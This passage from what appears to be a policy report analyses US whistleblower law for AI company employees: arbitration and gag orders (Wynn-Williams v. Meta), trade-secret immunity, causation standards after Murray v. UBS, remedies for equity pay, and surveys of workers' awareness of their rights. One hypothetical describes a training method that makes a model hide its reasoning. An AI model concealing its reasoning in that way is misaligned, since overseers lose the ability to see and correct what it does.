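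In April 2024 she sent the SEC a 78-page report alleging, among other things, that Meta had given Congress false testimony about its dealings with China. Rule 21F-17 would prevent Meta from using the agreement to stop such a report. The agreement also barred her from recovering money from "any claim brought on your behalf by any government agency." She calls this clause illegal. The SEC might agree if it covers whistleblower rewards, as Monolith's did, but Meta could argue that it doesn't, because the SEC doesn't bring cases on a whistleblower's behalf.

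Meta began an arbitration against Wynn-Williams in March 2025, days before her memoir, *Careless People*, came out. She did not attend the emergency hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to an old email address that it knew she no longer used. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop criticizing Meta, whether or not her criticism was true. He found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss," according to Insurance Journal (2025). He had no power over the publisher, so the book still went on sale.

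She asked him to withdraw the order. He refused on March 31 and wrote that she was not permitted to have "informal discussions with legislators," according to Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He reasoned that nothing would stop the legislators or their aides from repeating her allegations in public, a concern that would apply to almost anything a whistleblower tells Congress.

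Nine days later she testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley said Meta had "stopped at absolutely nothing" to prevent her testimony, according to Tech Policy Press. The arbitrator had mentioned only informal discussions, which arguably left her free to testify at a formal hearing. Meta would not tell a reporter whether it would seek to punish her for testifying.

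It does not appear to have done so. In March 2026 Meta asked for sanctions over her appearances at public events in Britain, where she says she never mentioned the company or her book. It sought $1,500 for each violation of the order, her income from the events, and its legal fees. In May she sat silently on stage at a literary festival. In the main arbitration, Meta is demanding $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement.

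Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in June 2026, arguing that the order violated the First Amendment. She also relied on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration. On September 4 the judge ruled against her because she had taken part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*).

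In November the federal appeals court for the region read the 2022 law broadly in a case against SpaceX, as The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Pleading Standard Test for EFAA Arbitration Exception* explains. Eight employees said that SpaceX had fired them over an open letter that objected, in part, to sexual harassment. The court let them keep their entire case, including their retaliation claims, out of arbitration without first showing that their harassment claims were legally sound. The ruling doesn't address the delay that defeated Wynn-Williams, and it would not help an AI worker whose only complaint was about a dangerous model.

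**The reaction in Congress.** Grassley (2025) wrote to Meta five days after the hearing to ask about its severance and non-disparagement agreements. In July 2026 Hawley demanded Meta's legal bills and records from the arbitration, and asked for documents on its disputes with other employees, according to The Daily Signal's *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (2026). He is investigating whether anyone has obstructed his subcommittee's inquiry. Both senators are Republicans and will lose control of their panels in January, so Democrats will decide how far to pursue these inquiries.

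No court has decided whether a private agreement can forbid someone to speak voluntarily to a legislator. The arbitrator's view doesn't bind anyone else, and he formed it in a dispute about promoting a book. A former AI employee who wrote privately to one senator would be in a more sympathetic position, and her company might never find out. But Meta's general ban on criticism, combined with an arbitration clause, exposed Wynn-Williams to the risk of heavy penalties for ordinary conversations with Senate staff, even though the agreement didn't mention Congress.

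Sarbanes-Oxley might not have helped Wynn-Williams much, because she had left Meta years earlier. A committee subpoena would have given her a stronger answer to the company.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI company, trade secrets could include a training method, a model's design, and perhaps some unpublished test results. An employee who reveals one without permission may owe the company damages.

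The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created an immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), that covers any individual, so a contractor who tests models is protected in the same way as an employee. A disclosure must meet three conditions unless it is made in a document filed in court under seal.

**The disclosure must be in confidence.** An email marked confidential and sent to an investigator should qualify, but a public post or testimony at an open hearing would not. Writing to Congress is less predictable because the Constitution protects a senator who reads the material aloud in the chamber. Immunity probably depends on how the employee disclosed the material, not on what the senator later does with it, but the employee would be wise to ask for confidentiality in writing first.

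**The disclosure must be made to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney.** The section doesn't define "government official." A senator is one in the ordinary sense, and Grassley, who often receives whistleblowers' reports himself, helped to write the provision. A company could argue that Congress meant officials who enforce the law, and that the federal bribery statute, unlike this section, expressly covers members of Congress. The employee has the better argument, especially if she writes to a committee that is investigating her company, but courts do not appear to have settled the point. She can avoid the question by talking to a lawyer first. An outside evaluator such as METR clearly doesn't qualify.

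**The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.** This is the hardest condition for AI workers to meet. Suppose the safety researcher discovers that a secret training method makes her company's model hide its reasoning, and she explains the method, in confidence, to a federal scientist who tests AI models. If she doesn't suspect that the company has broken any law, she has no immunity, however dangerous the method is.

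Even when a whistleblower statute covers danger, the condition can leave an employee open to a trade-secret suit. If the researcher worked in New York, section 740 could forbid the company to fire her for the report, but the company might still sue her over the trade secret. She could argue that the suit was itself retaliation. The company might struggle to prove much damage if the scientist had kept the method secret, but she would still have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

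SB 53 makes the condition easier to meet in California by creating new violations to report. If the researcher suspects that her company has made false statements about catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety framework, she can disclose the method when she reports this to the state. She doesn't have to be right, because the immunity covers a "suspected" violation. If the company has been honest and followed its framework, she may still be able to warn officials without revealing the secret, for example by describing what the model did but not how the company trained it.

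The immunity applies only to claims under trade-secret law. A company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement against someone who met all three conditions. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that deal with confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue the employee, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the act.

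### Copying documents

Documents make a report more convincing, but taking them is often riskier than describing them. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defense contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files because she suspected fraud against the government. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the company's claim against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers, but said she would have to show why she needed the documents she took. She could not, because she had copied so much, including material unrelated to her allegations.

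Section 1833(b) may not end such a case quickly. Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, left the office with boxes of documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he claimed immunity under the section. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start, because Loftus had not yet shown what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. The judge also ordered him to hand the documents over to the court. The immunity doesn't excuse getting into files without authorization.

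The safety researcher would be safer taking nothing and telling investigators exactly which documents to demand from the company, for example by giving the date and title of a test report. If she has good reason to fear that someone will destroy the report, a lawyer may advise her to copy only that report. She should not copy a model's weights, because their theft could itself be dangerous and she almost certainly doesn't need them to explain a danger.

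### Classified and export-controlled information

Section 1833(b) doesn't protect anyone from the criminal laws on classified information. AI companies do classified work for the government, and an employee who learns secrets through it can't simply email them to a senator. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and an ordinary Senate office may have no secure way to receive the material. The employee would normally have to go through an inspector general or another authorized route.

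Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because information about their design can be secret from the moment it exists, even if no government employee produced it. A tester who asks a model to design a nuclear weapon could therefore create restricted information by accident. If the model gave a good answer, she could tell a senator that the model had failed a nuclear safety test, but she should not include the answer.

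Export-control laws restrict sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with some foreign nationals inside the United States. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. An employee who gives a controlled technical file to an American investigator in Washington is unlikely to break these laws, but she could break them by sending it to a foreign journalist or to an outside evaluator with foreign staff. Few warnings about AI need that much technical detail. A lawyer can help her decide what to leave out, and section 1833(b) allows her to show the lawyer trade secrets if she suspects a violation of law. She should not show the lawyer classified material unless the government has cleared the lawyer to see it.

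## Proving retaliation and what a worker can recover

A whistleblower who reports the right subject to the right recipient can still lose in court if she files too late or can't show that her disclosure helped cause her employer's action against her. Even if she wins, she may recover much less than she lost, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares and most whistleblower statutes don't mention shares.

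### How a case runs

Suppose the safety researcher works for a listed company that lied to investors about her test results. She tells a senator, and the company fires her on January 8, 2027. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley gives her 180 days, until July 7, to file a complaint with the Labor Department. Severance talks normally don't extend the deadline.

OSHA, the department's investigator, asks the company for its side and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe it retaliated. If so, OSHA can order the company to take her back while the dispute continues. Either side can object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, the *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* lets her move the case to a federal court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case afresh, and she can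 ask for a jury.

An employee of a federal contractor starts by complaining to an inspector general, and has three years to do so. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector general has 180 days to report, or up to twice as long if the employee agrees. The agency's head then has 30 days to grant or refuse relief. The employee can sue if the agency refuses, or if 210 days pass without an order and she has not agreed to an extension. If she sues, the company can show the jury the inspector general's findings, so a careless investigation can still hurt her case.

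Dodd-Frank and the state laws let her go straight to court.

### Two tests of causation

The company will probably say it fired the researcher for missing deadlines, and that may be partly true. The result can then depend on which of two tests the court applies.

Under the but-for test, a fired worker must prove that she would still have her job if she had kept quiet, though her disclosure doesn't have to be the only reason she was fired. Under the easier contributing-factor test, she only has to prove that the disclosure played some part in the firing. She then wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

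Suppose the jury is sure that her letter to the senator played some part in her firing, but sees an even chance that the company would have fired her anyway over the deadlines. She loses under the but-for test, because she had to show that the letter probably made the difference. She wins under the contributing-factor test, because the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She would win even if the jury put that chance at 60%, because "clear and convincing" means considerably more than "probably."

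Congress adopted the easier test because earlier law had put an "excessively heavy burden" on whistleblowers, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard as Sarbanes-Oxley.

Federal employees have the most generous version of the test. They can meet their part by showing that the official who acted against them knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The same rule applies under both contractor statutes. If an executive learned of an engineer's letter to a senator and fired her three weeks later, she might need no other evidence of causation, although the company could still try to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

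Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because a worker who is fired has to show that the company knew or suspected she was the source.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where he wrote reports for customers about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Securities rules required the reports to reflect his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him to write what the business wanted. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint.

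A jury found for Murray in 2017. It awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-financial harm, and the court added about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One*. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent."

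In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement to prove "retaliatory intent," which it took to mean something like animus, or hostility toward the whistleblower. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't mention animus, and the Court held that requiring it would undermine the contributing-factor test. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be punished for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that such an employer can protect itself by proving it would have done the same to someone who had reported nothing.

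This could help AI workers, because a company may sincerely believe it is being kind or prudent. Suppose a manager thinks a tester's complaints to the SEC have exhausted her, so he moves her to a job without access to new models. He bears her no ill will, but he moved her because of the complaints, so she can still win if the transfer left her worse off.

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, by a vote of two to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that the disclosure must actually help to cause the firing. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. Her disclosure affected how the firing came about, but it may not have been a reason for it.

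In the petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), Murray counted eight federal appeals courts that had adopted the broader definition. The Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The narrower definition therefore still applies to Sarbanes-Oxley cases in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The appeals court that covers California has used the broader one, so evidence that fails in Manhattan might persuade a jury in San Francisco.

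A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Law360, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*). The parties settled the next month, 14 years after Murray first sued (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

### Deadlines and remedies compared

| Law | Deadline | First forum | Causation test | Main remedies | Does it bar forced arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
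| Whistleblower Protection Act | None fixed, but the Special Counsel may drop a complaint about events known for over three years | Usually the Office of Special Counsel | Contributing factor | Job back, back pay, other damages, legal fees | Not addressed; rarely an issue for federal staff |
| Contractor statutes | Three years | Inspector general | Contributing factor | Job back, back pay, other damages, legal fees | Disputed |
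| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | 180 days | Labor Department | Contributing factor | Job back, back pay with interest, special damages, legal fees | Yes |
| Dodd-Frank | Six years after the retaliation, or three after learning the key facts; never over ten | Federal court | "Because of," probably but-for | Job back, double back pay with interest, legal fees | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Generally three years | Court, or the state Labor Commissioner within one year | Contributing factor | Lost pay, other damages, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees | No |
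| SB 53 | Not stated; probably three years | Court | Contributing factor | Damages, court orders, legal fees | No |
| New York section 740 | Two years | Court | "Because," probably but-for | Job back or future pay, lost pay and benefits, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | No |

The best law for the researcher to use may depend on how long she waits to bring a claim. After seven months, she has lost her claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but may still have one under Dodd-Frank if she reported to the SEC before the company fired her. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around October 1, 2026 would probably have until about October 2029 to sue under section 1102.5.

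Dodd-Frank doubles back pay, but the remedies listed for it in the U.S. Code don't include damages for distress or a ruined reputation. Several courts have allowed those damages under Sarbanes-Oxley, so Dodd-Frank isn't always the more generous law. Under Dodd-Frank, Murray's back pay would have doubled to about $1.3 million, but he might not have received the other $250,000.

Formally, the usual remedy is getting the job back. That may suit an engineer at a large company who can join another team, but a safety researcher would return to managers who fired her and who control her access to unreleased models. Courts sometimes award future pay instead when the working relationship has broken down.

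Under the two California laws, an employee can seek faster relief by asking a judge for a temporary order, such as one keeping her in her job, while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is much easier than proving her whole case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads SB 53 as also allowing covered employees to sue for damages, although the act is clearer about court orders and legal fees.

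California also presumes retaliation in many cases when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her report, but the employer can rebut the presumption. Ganz and Koch recommend a similar rule for any AI whistleblower law.

### Who has to arbitrate

Sarbanes-Oxley is the only law in the table that clearly lets a worker refuse to arbitrate under an agreement signed before the dispute. Congress added that right to Sarbanes-Oxley through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 but left it out of Dodd-Frank's own ban on retaliation, and two federal appeals courts have since sent claims under that ban to arbitration. Murray first sued under Dodd-Frank, but a judge sent the claim to arbitration in January 2014, and he then brought his case under Sarbanes-Oxley.

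The contractor statutes are harder to interpret because they bar any agreement from waiving a worker's "rights and remedies" but don't mention arbitration. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer, Incorporated* (Oldham, 2020), a federal appeals court held that the civilian statute leaves arbitration agreements enforceable. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* explains that the court saw a jury trial as a way of enforcing a worker's rights, not as one of those rights. According to LexBlog's *Pending SCOTUS Cert Petition* (2022), James Robertson's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the federal government agreed with their reading of the statute. The appeals court's ruling still stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Courts elsewhere could disagree, but a contractor's employee who has signed an arbitration agreement can't count on a jury trial.

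The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that restrict arbitration agreements, and in 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that barred employers from requiring them. An AI worker whose only claim is under section 1102.5, SB 53 or section 740 may therefore have to argue it in private arbitration.

### How often workers win

Few Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers won in the law's early years. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the Labor Department's decisions from the first three years and reported in 2007 that employees had won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of appeals. He found that officials had read the law's protections narrowly, but the department's review board has since interpreted the law more generously. More workers get something than the win rates suggest, because employers settle some of the stronger claims.

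Success rates are hard to judge for federal employees too, because the strong results the Office of Special Counsel reported for fiscal 2026 don't show what share of complainants got help.

Rewards are even rarer. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Many of those tips were probably mistaken or of little use, so an engineer with internal documents has better odds than average. She would still be unwise to give up her salary expecting an award.

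### Pay in shares

AI companies typically grant employees shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually over several years. If the company fires her, she normally loses the shares that have not yet vested. If she joined before the company's value rose sharply, she can lose much more in shares than in salary.

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For example, a company might fire an engineer who earns that much, half of it in equity. If her case takes two years and she earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit in the meantime, a court would normally subtract those earnings from her back pay.

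| | Salary only | Salary and equity |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over two years | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |
| After subtracting $400,000 earned elsewhere | $157,000 | $714,000 |
| Doubled under Dodd-Frank | $314,000 | $1,428,000 |

Leaving out the equity halves her lost pay but cuts her award by almost four-fifths, because the court subtracts the same outside earnings from a smaller amount. If she had found a new job with a salary of $278,500 and no equity, an award based on salary alone would have been zero.

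She has a good argument for including the shares. Sarbanes-Oxley provides "all relief necessary to make the employee whole," and New York's law covers lost "remuneration" as well as wages. Ganz and Koch think that case law probably allows workers to recover lost equity, and perhaps double it under Dodd-Frank. But they want legislators to make this explicit, because doubt about such a large part of her pay could deter her from speaking.

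The court would also have to decide how to value the shares. Suppose the shares that would have vested during those two years were worth $557,000 on the day the company fired her, and their price had doubled by the trial. She would ask for $1,114,000, and the company would argue for the earlier value. A listed company's shares have a daily market price, but OpenAI is private, so the parties would have to rely on its fundraising rounds or on experts.

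Back pay covers only the period before judgment. To get any shares that would have vested in the two years after that, the engineer would need her job back or an award of future pay that included them.

### Workers on visas

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. A worker who is fired while on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She may have less time if her authorized stay ends sooner. Ganz and Koch write that a worker's visa "will be revoked" if her company fires her, which overstates how quickly she must leave.

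Her case would take much longer than sixty days. If the company fired her on January 8, she might have to leave by about March 9. Even if she complained to the Labor Department the day she was fired, she couldn't take a Sarbanes-Oxley case to court until July. She could continue the case from abroad, but meeting her lawyers and testifying would be harder, and she might need a new visa to return to her old job.

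A sought-after researcher may find another visa sponsor within days, but someone in a specialized safety role may not, particularly if the few companies that do such work know why she lost her job. A temporary order under California law might help her most, because it could keep her employed while a judge considered the case. Ganz and Koch propose letting such workers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct they reported took place.

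### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

Court records don't show what happens to whistleblowers who never sue. Beri and Baker instead looked at whole careers, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes researching each case in interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

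| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career was largely unaffected | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figures are ranges because some information was missing. The lower figure for career harm counts only the 13 people whose careers clearly suffered, and the upper figure adds those for whom Beri and Baker couldn't tell. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two were later identified.

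Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their final report. Under US law, the order of those reports can decide whether a worker is protected, and someone who is angry or frightened may not check the rules before reporting. Beri and Baker had the impression that many of the whistleblowers were highly distressed, and they recommend that an AI whistleblower office offer advice before people report.

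An AI engineer can't use the study to estimate her own odds. With only 30 cases, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a result near 50%. This sample is also limited to famous people whose warnings succeeded, so it leaves out those who were ignored or stayed silent. Beri and Baker think the 13% figure for anonymity is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known.

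The figures for career harm could be biased in either direction. Journalists may prefer stories of brutal retaliation, which would make the figures too high. But fame can also bring book contracts and speaking invitations that an obscure whistleblower would not get, which would make them too low. Erin Brockovich, who is in the sample, received $2.5 million from the settlement of the pollution case that made her famous. She never worked for the company she exposed, so it could not have fired her.

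## What workers know about their rights

An engineer who has never heard of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can lose her claim under it within six months of being fired. Another may know about the law but lose its protection by reporting to someone the law doesn't cover.

A safety researcher at an AI company needs to know more than that whistleblower laws exist. She has to know whether one covers her company, her job and the danger she has found, and whom it allows her to tell. Even then, she may stay silent if she doesn't trust the law to work. Surveys often treat awareness as a single thing, and none has measured all of these things among AI employees. The most detailed evidence is about federal workers, and much of it is old.

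### The general workforce

*Trust @Work* (2026), by the law firm Outten & Golden, reports a survey of 1,051 employed US adults that a research company conducted for the firm in November 2025. Among all respondents, 44% did not know of government programs, such as the SEC's, that offer protection from retaliation and large rewards for reporting corporate fraud. Among women, the figure was 48%. Outten & Golden represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that workers need help.

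The question measured only whether people had heard of such programs. An OpenAI engineer could truthfully answer yes without knowing whether the SEC's program covered her concern. The wording could have skewed the result in either direction. Some people may have claimed to know about a program because the question described it, while others may have known about protections for reporting workplace-safety problems but not fraud.

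A third of respondents said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting problems at work, including 41% of those aged 18 to 34 and 8% of those 65 or older. But 73% said they would be comfortable reporting illegal or unethical conduct to management. At least 6% must have given both answers, perhaps because they had different kinds of problems in mind. The firm also found that 95% trusted their employers to take complaints seriously, but this doesn't show whether they trusted the law to protect them from retaliation.

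### Federal employees

GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (1992) came closer to separating these kinds of knowledge. Three years after Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act, GAO sent questionnaires to a random sample of federal employees, and 1,055 (78%) replied.

| What GAO asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a law protects federal whistleblowers | 83% were at least somewhat aware of one |
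| How the law protects them | 73% knew this only to some extent, or hardly at all |
| Where to report misconduct | 61% had enough information only to some extent, or hardly at all; another 8% could not judge |
| Whether the protection is adequate | 13% said yes and 36% said no; 43% could not judge |

Most employees had heard of the law, but far fewer understood it. Only 24% remembered getting information about their rights from their own agency. Nearly half had heard about those rights elsewhere, most often from newspapers.

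GAO also asked employees who were willing to report misconduct or were undecided whom they would tell. Half were very willing to use a government hotline and 43% to tell a manager, but only 21% were very willing to tell a member of Congress.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) ran larger surveys in 1992 and 2010. According to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 67% of employees in 1992 knew little or nothing about what they could do if they suffered retaliation. In the 2010 survey, which about 42,000 people answered, 33% said that not knowing whom to tell would affect their decision to report a problem, and 58% said the same of worrying that what they had seen might not count as illegal, wasteful or dangerous enough. AI workers probably have even more reason for such doubts, because they have to compare several statutes that cover different subjects.

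More than half of the employees surveyed in 2010 thought the protections were adequate, and 28% thought they were inadequate. Respondents trusted federal watchdog agencies more than they trusted Congress to keep their identity secret and to take a report seriously. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, 33% told their immediate supervisor and 1.8% told a member of Congress or congressional staff. About a third told no one.

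Some federal employees may remember rules that no longer apply to them. For example, an official whose job President Trump moved into Schedule Policy/Career in June 2026 can no longer take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, though she may correctly remember learning that she could.

### AI employees

There is much less evidence about AI workers. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* says the group's interviews with current and former insiders show that many don't know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. One insider felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected using an official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

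These accounts are plausible, but AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People who talk to a group that supports whistleblowers may be more worried than their colleagues. The interviews, as AIWI describes them, were about company procedures, so they don't show whether AI employees know the law.

AIWI also counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The count doesn't show whether these people knew that private-sector employees usually lose their legal protection by going to the press. Some may have known and decided that anonymity was safer than any statute.

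Researchers at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in several industries and found that they could readily identify ethical risks in their systems, but many lacked the authority and support to do anything about them. The study suggests that ignorance of the dangers is not the main obstacle, but it didn't measure what the engineers knew about their legal rights.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that may provide better evidence. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers concerns they could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. To exclude impostors, it includes trivial questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer. In June 2026 AIWI was still promising a report, and it doesn't appear to have published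 any results since.

There is therefore no reliable figure for the share of AI employees who know their legal rights. The survey may not provide one even when the results appear, because participation is voluntary, every question is optional, and the topics AIWI has announced don't clearly include whether employees know which laws protect them.

### Who has to tell workers about their rights

Several laws require employers to inform their staff, but they differ in who must receive the information and what it covers.

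| Duty | Who must be informed | How | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal No FEAR Act | Federal employees | Training at least every two years | Rights and remedies against retaliation and discrimination |
| Civilian contractor statute, section 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Written notice in the workforce's main language | Their rights under section 4712 |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees, contractors and consultants who sign agreements about confidential information | Notice in the agreement, or a reference in it to a company policy | Immunity for certain disclosures of trade secrets |
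| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | A workplace posting, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or a written notice each year that they acknowledge | Their rights under SB 53 |

The trade-secret notice probably reaches more AI workers than any other, because nearly all of them sign confidentiality agreements. But an employee who learns from it when she is immune from a trade-secret claim could easily assume, wrongly, that the same immunity protects her job.

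SB 53's notice is weak in a different way because it goes only to covered employees. If a company sends annual notices, it has to decide who is covered, so a tester who receives one learns that her employer considers her covered, which could help her if the company later denied it. If the company puts up a poster instead, she has to work out for herself whether her job qualifies.

A product engineer who isn't a covered employee has no right to either kind of notice. But California separately requires employers to display a list of whistleblower rights and the Attorney General's hotline number, and New York's section 740 requires a posted notice.

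Anthropic's employees gained the protection of Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley in November 2026, but the section doesn't require employers to tell staff about it.

### What happens to the contractor notice

The duty to inform contractors' employees of their rights is met only if a government contracting officer puts a clause in the contract, the company reads it, and the company then tells its staff. Auditors have found failures at each of these steps.

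GAO's *Contractor Whistleblower Protections Pilot Program* (2017) found new contracts without the required clause at all four departments it examined closely. GAO also contacted 13 contractors, and some of the seven that replied didn't know they had to inform their workers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Compliance with Whistleblower Protection Requirements in FY 2020 Contracts* (2023) estimated that 95% of the contracts contained the clause. But in a smaller group of 74 contracts, officials had checked only three times that the company had told its workers. The auditors contacted eight of the companies that nobody had checked, and all eight could produce posters, training plans or similar evidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that some companies inform their workers even when officials don't check.

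A year later, the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections for Contractor and Grantee Employees* (2024) found that the department had no process to ensure that workers received the notice. None of the 29 grants the inspectors reviewed referred specifically to the rule on whistleblower protections. A department official argued that contractors were responsible for ensuring that workers were notified, but the statute gives that responsibility to the head of each agency.

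According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Procedural Reform Recommendation for the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2020), a prison contractor that had retaliated against an employee had also failed to inform its employees of their rights in writing. As the Defense Department's auditors noted, workers still have their rights without the notice, but they are less likely to use them.

Since November 2023, the requirement has applied to civilian contracts of any size. The official clause, *Contractor Employee Whistleblower Rights* (2023) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, states that "employees working on this contract" have the statute's rights. But an AI researcher who works only on consumer products might conclude from this wording that she isn't covered, although the statute's text seems to protect the company's whole staff. She might also never see the clause if her company's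 only federal work is under an "other transaction" agreement, because the regulation generally doesn't govern such agreements.

A worker who knows about the contractor statute might still not trust it. GAO found that 14 departments received 127 retaliation complaints from employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees from July 2013 to the end of 2015. The departments' inspectors general investigated 44 of them and did not find retaliation in any. Some of the complaints may have been weak, but this record would have given a worker little reason for confidence.

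### Do notices work?

The best evidence that informing workers makes a difference comes from MSPB's surveys of federal employees. In 1992, 79% said their agency had not specifically told them about their rights if they suffered retaliation. In 2010, after Congress made training mandatory, 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights and 24% disagreed. The questions were worded differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

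In 2010, 74% of employees who said their agency had educated them thought the protections against retaliation were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. This doesn't show that training creates trust. Agencies that treat whistleblowers well may also train their staff better, and employees who already distrust their agency may be less likely to remember the training or give it credit.

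Employees seem to have become more likely to act when they face retaliation. Among those who believed they had suffered or been threatened with it, the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel rose from 1.9% in 1992 to 9.2% in 2010, and the share who did nothing fell from 45% to 26%. MSPB thinks education may have contributed, but only about 400 people in the 2010 survey were in this group, and much else changed in those 18 years.

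Notices can also leave out the most useful information. In GAO's 1992 survey, only 23% of the employees whose agencies had informed them of their rights remembered learning what the Office of Special Counsel does, although it is the main agency that investigates retaliation against them. An AI company could likewise put up a poster assuring staff of their right to speak up without telling them whether a letter to a senator is protected.

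None of these studies was an experiment. A company could run one cheaply by sending a detailed notice to a random half of its covered employees a month before the rest. Before the second group received the notice, the company would ask both groups whom they can report to under SB 53.

### What AI companies tell their staff

Many employees will read their company's whistleblowing policy before any statute, because most people raise a concern internally first. According to Outten & Golden, more than 75% of the insiders who received SEC awards in fiscal 2021 had raised their concerns inside the company, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about them.

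OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, it was still the only frontier AI company to have done so, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). More than 30 organizations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would follow.

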